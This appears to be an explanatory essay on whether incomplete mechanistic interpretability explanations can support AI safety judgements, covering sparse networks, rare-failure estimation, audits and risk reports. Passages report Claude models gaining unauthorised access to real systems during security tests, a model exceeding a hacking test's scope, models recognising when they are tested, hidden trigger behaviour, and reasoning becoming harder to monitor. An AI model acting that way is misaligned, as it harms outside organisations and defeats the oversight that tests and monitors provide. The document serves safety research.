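CircuitLasso took only three times as long on the largest language model as on the smallest, although the largest has about 130 times as many parameters. It selected 59 features on the largest and 41 on the smallest. After the researchers removed the gender features and retrained the final predictor, accuracy on the largest model rose from 71% to 97%. This supports the idea that a coarse model can stay small when the question is fixed. But the times exclude training the dictionaries, which other researchers had already done, and interpreting the features by hand. The analysis also covered only one layer.

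Tracing connections from one layer's dictionary to the next takes much more work, because the number of possible connections is the square of the dictionary's size. Two dictionaries of 16 million features have over 250 trillion possible connections between them. CircuitLasso looks for connections using regression, which finds associations that may not be causes. In GPT-2 small, for example, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst with one for words such as "himself", probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences. The method avoids the hard search for a smallest circuit, but does not guarantee that its circuit is the smallest or even that it reproduces the network's behaviour.

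### Shorter proofs and looser guarantees

Guarantees exist only for much smaller networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues used explanations to shorten proofs of how well toy networks pick the largest number in a list, but the guarantee got looser wherever the explanation left something out.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 point and ten small leftover effects can each add or subtract 0.15 points. If their signs are random, they usually total about half a point and the answer is still correct. Running the network on every list would confirm this. A short proof that doesn't track each effect has to assume that all ten reduce the lead, by a total of 1.5 points, so it can't guarantee the answer.

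Larger networks have many more leftover effects, which Gross and colleagues see as the main obstacle to short proofs. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies to its output. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how leftover effects typically combine. Such estimates might work for larger networks, but they would no longer rule out rare failures.

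### Counting parts, wiring and meaning

Dictionary size, circuit size and proof length each measure only part of what an explanation costs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposed a single total in May 2026. It divides a network into parts and adds up three lengths:

compositional description length = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

The first two terms describe how the parts are connected and what each one computes. The third is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to ideas the interpreter already has, so it varies between interpreters. The paper proves that the shortest explanation is no longer than the total. It also requires the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to rebuild that part to within a chosen error, which excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function".

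Dividing a network more finely makes the parts simpler but adds wiring. It shortens the total description only if the bits saved on parts and wiring exceed any increase in the interpretation term. Suppose an interpreter replaces a block of 10 million bits with 1,000 parts of 2,000 bits each, and the wiring takes 1 million bits. The parts and wiring together take 3 million bits, which saves 7 million. If the old block took 1,000 bits to interpret and each new part takes 500, interpretation adds about half a million bits and the division is still worthwhile. If each part involves an unfamiliar idea that takes 10,000 bits to explain, interpretation adds about 10 million bits, which is more than the division saves.

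Nobody can measure the interpretation term directly. The paper's guarantee that a more compressed description is also a better explanation holds only if the interpreter uses a code in which shorter descriptions are always easier to interpret. The paper acknowledges that this choice of code builds in a hopeful assumption.

The paper also cites a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken into a manageable number of small pieces. The theorem doesn't show that a person could understand the result, because a network's own additions and multiplications are already such pieces, and there are billions of them.

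### Networks with few connections

Developers can train a network that is easier to describe instead of looking for a better description of a finished one. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. They then measured the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark.

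The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Removing everything outside the circuits barely affected performance on the tasks, but removing the circuits severely damaged it.

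Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits. Their explanation of how a network counts nested brackets led to a testable prediction. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the network fail to detect the nesting. Long lists did cause this error, both in that network and in ordinary networks of similar ability.

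Even these circuits were not always easy to isolate. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and its less important components add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing which task to look at.

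Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. Making a network sparser without changing its total size also makes it less capable, but widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and simplified its circuits. Researchers have struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that weight-sparse networks will probably never match the most capable systems.

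The remaining weights may be understandable one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of them have their own explanation, far more than in ordinary networks. But a description of the network must also record where these weights are. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, more than the 8 bits that might store its value. Most of the description would then be positions, which count as wiring in compositional description length.

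### Networks with few active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons rather than restricting the weights, which made the neurons much easier to label. A language model given only a neuron's description was right 87% of the time about whether the neuron would be active on a new passage, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

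They then looked for circuits behind individual predictions. In one story, Jack is hungry and goes looking for something to eat. Given the text up to "eat", the network predicts that word, and 11 neurons were enough to give it 95% of its usual probability. They tried 15 more prompts, and for 14 of them a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer was enough. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

Capability fell less than with sparse weights. The sparse network needed eight times as many neurons in each layer to predict text as well as an ordinary one. Across 35 networks of different widths and sparsity, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep predictions equally good. If that held for large systems, making them sparse might be practical. But these networks learned only from simple children's stories, and Korznikov and colleagues say that networks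 of this size cannot represent features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

They also trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller block mixed signals from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One neuron in the smaller block combined signals for parts of the body, verbs that follow "they", and expressions of time. An interpreter of an ordinary language model has to untangle mixtures like this without knowing what went into them.

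Gao and colleagues have begun to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. They train a sparse network alongside an ordinary network that is already trained, with a translation between the two at each layer. In a test on four-layer networks, they changed the sparse network's record of whether a quotation mark was single or double and translated the change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark.

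They think that explaining everything a frontier system does in this way would take too many resources to be practical. Even on optimistic assumptions, the circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and they accept that some capabilities may have no simple description. They propose training sparse networks to match a frontier system only on a narrow range of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusing requests.

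## Whether an incomplete explanation can support a safety judgement

A sparse network that matches a frontier system only on deception leaves nearly everything else about that system unexplained. A safety team might accept this, because it only has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release, not understand all of it. The team can already run tests, so an explanation is worth the effort only if it reveals something about failures that the tests don't.

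### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs. The chance that n randomly chosen tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If pn is 3, that chance is about 5%. A team that has run n tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the system a million times a day, it might fail anywhere from zero to 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day takes 3 million tests without a failure, and one a year takes about 1.1 billion. How low the limit needs to be depends on how bad each failure is, so the team again has to choose its penalties.

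The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. It could pass a billion tests in 2026 and still fail every time in 2032.

An explanation can lower the limit by narrowing down where failures can occur. Suppose an interpreter establishes that a system can leak private data only when a certain part of the network is active, and that this part is active on one input in 1,000. The team collects 3,000 inputs that activate it and finds no leaks. The upper limit is then 0.1% of the inputs that activate this part, or one in a million of all inputs. That lowers the limit from 1,000 leaks a day to one.

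This calculation assumes that the interpreter has found the only route to a leak. If there may be others, the ordinary tests still can't rule out 1,000 leaks a day from them. The explanation can leave out everything about the network that is unrelated to leaks, but it has to cover every way a leak could happen.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Another approach is to estimate the failure rate directly, even when failures are too rare for any test to have caught one. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One of their methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate to account for that search.

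Suppose a system fails on 30% of inputs that contain a certain word, and the word occurs in one input in 10 million. A sampler that puts the word into half of its inputs will produce about 150 failures in 1,000 tests. Inputs with the word are 5 million times more common in these tests than in real use, so dividing the 15% failure rate by 5 million gives the correct rate of 3 failures in 100 million. But if the search never finds the word, the estimate will be far too low.

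The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is trying to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights without running it. For example, suppose a neuron adds up 256 independent inputs, each of which follows a bell curve and has its own weight. The sum also follows a bell curve, and the weights determine how wide it is. If the neuron becomes active only when the sum is more than five standard deviations above average, anyone who has the weights can calculate that this happens about once in 3.5 million runs, so a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it.

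In later layers the activity no longer follows an exact bell curve. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that tracks the main departures from a bell curve layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was even larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as N samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. In the example of 3,000 tests, that would mean estimating a failure rate of one in 300,000, or about three failures a day.

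But those networks had random weights, as a network does before training, and their inputs followed a bell curve. In a trained network, much more specific departures from the bell curve can matter, and the algorithm doesn't yet track these. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC on the problem, says that methods for trained networks are "remarkably hard" to produce and that the existing ones break down as networks get deeper.

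Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out how the group hopes to extend its work to trained networks. Its basic rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, and 55 of 100 randomly chosen numbers do. Sampling gives an estimate of 55%. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a reason to expect half and treats the numbers as unrelated to one another. It therefore doesn't use the 100 results to revise its estimate for the other billion numbers, and its overall estimate moves by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

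Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the numbers have structure that the estimator doesn't account for. ARC therefore wants to watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and give that record to the estimator. Inspecting only the finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could in principle be scrambled in the same way. With a good enough estimator, developers could estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the network to reduce it, without seeing such a failure.

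In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also explain it. He puts the second bet at less than 50-50, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A person would only have to read the final estimate, so the length of the explanation matters much less here, but the amount of computation needed to find it matters just as much.

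### The case against reverse-engineering

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that detailed explanations of this kind are achievable, and argue against trying to trace a network's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. A network's behaviour comes from many weak interactions between its parts, and scientists usually study systems like that from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules of air.

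The weights of an advanced system take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such compression were possible, the system itself could probably have been far smaller. They also warn that compression keeps general patterns but loses edge cases, where many of the dangers are. An explanation that is right about 99.9% of inputs could still be wrong about all 1,000 daily failures in the earlier example.

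People who doubt that an incomplete explanation can support a safety judgement cite the field's track record. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relied on, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

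Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce funding for this work but not end it. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns spread across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a system more honest.

The argument from compression is a strong objection to complete explanations but a weak one to single facts. The sentence "this network checks whether it is being tested" is under a hundred bytes long, and knowing it wouldn't help anyone build a smaller network. The warning about edge cases also applies to representation engineering, since a pattern that tracks honesty in ordinary conversations may not track it in rare ones. Researchers can test whether strengthening the pattern makes a system more honest, but the rule of three also limits what those tests can establish.

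### The case for a brain scan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks interpretability should be a priority because testing is too weak to rely on. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) compares testing a system for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but it is obviously unreliable. Amodei also thinks people disagree so much about deceptive AI because nobody can look inside a system and catch it planning to deceive. Developers can find jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a system's safeguards, only by trial and error. An interpreter who could see inside the system might block them systematically.

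Amodei wants interpretability to work like an MRI scan for AI models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. In 2025 Amodei thought it very likely that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, but worried that extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

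A safety judgement doesn't require a complete explanation. Amodei estimates that even a small language model may contain a billion or more concepts, and the 30 million or so features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be about 3% of a billion. Doctors use MRI scans without understanding everything in the body, but radiologists know what a tumour looks like because they have seen thousands. Interpreters have very few confirmed cases of a network planning to deceive anyone outside an artificial experiment, so they have little to compare their findings with.

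### Partial tools judged by their results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say the team now works directly on safety problems where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment. On this view, a tool is worth using if it helps with a task, even when much of the network remains unexplained.

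Neel Nanda, who leads the team, began a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 is a real counterpart to the network in Jenner's example. An interpreter who finds the internal pattern that accompanies this recognition can suppress that pattern and repeat the tests. If the system then behaves worse, the original results were probably too favourable. The interpreter can learn this while understanding very little of the rest of the network.

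A partial tool can also reduce harm without explaining it. Suppose a detector that reads internal activity catches 90% of failures. In the earlier example, at most 100 failures a day would then get through instead of 1,000. If the detector also blocked 1% of harmless outputs, users would lose about 10,000 of those a day. The 90% rate would be hard to confirm, because the 3,000 clean tests contain no failures and the team would have to create some to test the detector.

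### Planted flaws and real ones

Amodei briefly describes an audit Anthropic ran in which one team deliberately trained a problem into a language model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can contribute to an audit, but not how much. In the later experiment with the verbalizer's descriptions, an agent without the training data succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts.

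A method with that success rate gives useful leads, but a search that finds nothing gives little reassurance. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a hidden motive, and the agent searches once and finds nothing. Even if the agent never gives false alarms, the chance of a hidden motive falls only to about 18%.

Searching records of what systems have done can also miss real failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but missed the fourth because it had overlooked the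 set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would almost certainly have contained none of the four.

Serious failures can be far more common in a particular setting than on average. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The two sets of figures cover different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an average over all of a system's uses may reveal little about its behaviour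 in one of them.

The incidents have also influenced what interpreters work on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, including monitoring systems for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigations of incidents often depend on what a system was "thinking" when it acted, which its transcript may not reveal.

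Jack Lindsey's other reasons include evidence that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly.

The update appeared four weeks before the start of 2027, the year named in Anthropic's goal. It brings the team closer to the approach DeepMind's team announced a year earlier. The change is only weak evidence that full understanding is out of reach, because Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgent uses for partial understanding.

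### Coarse answers that have held up

The coarse explanations that have worked best so far concern faults that people already suspected or had seen, such as a model's use of gender to predict professions and Claude Opus 4.6's stray replies in Russian. The clearest success on new cases is the explanation of the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted errors on long lists, but that circuit has little to do with safety.

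Other coarse answers, such as those about neurons in Chinchilla and the dictionaries meant to detect harmful intent, have failed on new cases or done worse than a simpler method. No coarse answer has a comparable record of success on the broadest safety question, which is whether a system has any dangerous tendency that nobody suspects.

### Danger in the unexplained part

*Lurking in the Noise* uses a story to argue that relying on a nearly complete explanation can be fatal. A biologist who wants to sterilise a dangerous bacterium has a model of how it turns DNA into RNA and RNA into proteins. The model accounts for 90% of the variation in protein production, and the biologist treats the rest as noise. None of the bacterium's proteins senses heat or works above 40 °C, so the biologist heats everything to 40 °C. But the unexplained 10% was caused by the folding of RNA, and one piece of RNA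 is folded into a knot that opens in the heat and sets off the production of proteins that protect the bacterium. The bacterium survives and kills the biologist.

Evolution shaped the whole bacterium, including the parts that the biologist left out of the model. Training also shapes the whole of a neural network, so whatever an explanation omits may be doing something important. The essay adds that training a system to look safe to an interpretability tool is especially risky, because it can push dangerous behaviour into the parts the tool doesn't cover.

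The evidence from sparse autoencoders supports part of this argument. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activity with a dictionary's reconstruction, its predictions got much worse, so the missing part clearly helped the model predict. But the essay also claims that every part of a sufficiently smart model is optimised to kill people. A commenter objected that even a dangerous bacterium evolves to spread, not to kill. Developers likewise train networks to predict text and complete tasks, which doesn't make the unexplained part more dangerous than the rest. The argument does establish that an interpreter can't treat "90% explained" as a 90% chance of having found the danger.

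### Combining several partial checks

One reply is that different checks can catch faults that others miss. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious hidden fault. It runs five checks, each of which would miss half of such faults but never gives a false alarm. If the checks are independent, only one fault in 32 gets past all five, and five clean results reduce the chance of a hidden fault from 20% to about 0.8%.

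Now suppose that none of the checks can detect one fault in ten. Five clean results then leave about a 3% chance of a fault, and adding more checks of these kinds can't bring it below 2.4%. The argument about the unexplained part therefore still applies if all the checks miss the same faults. *Lurking in the Noise* itself accepts that imperfect tools can serve as a check on a training method, as long as the developer doesn't train the system to pass them.

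Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several partial checks to argue that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic concludes from each of these only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges one possible common cause of failure, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could make both the current assessment and the record of earlier models look better than they should.

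METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

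The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Judging a system safe because its capabilities are limited doesn't require much understanding of its aims, since a system that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. This argument doesn't work for a much more capable system. To judge that system safe, a developer would need either safeguards that work regardless of its aims or far better evidence about those aims than the partial explanations of 2026 provide.
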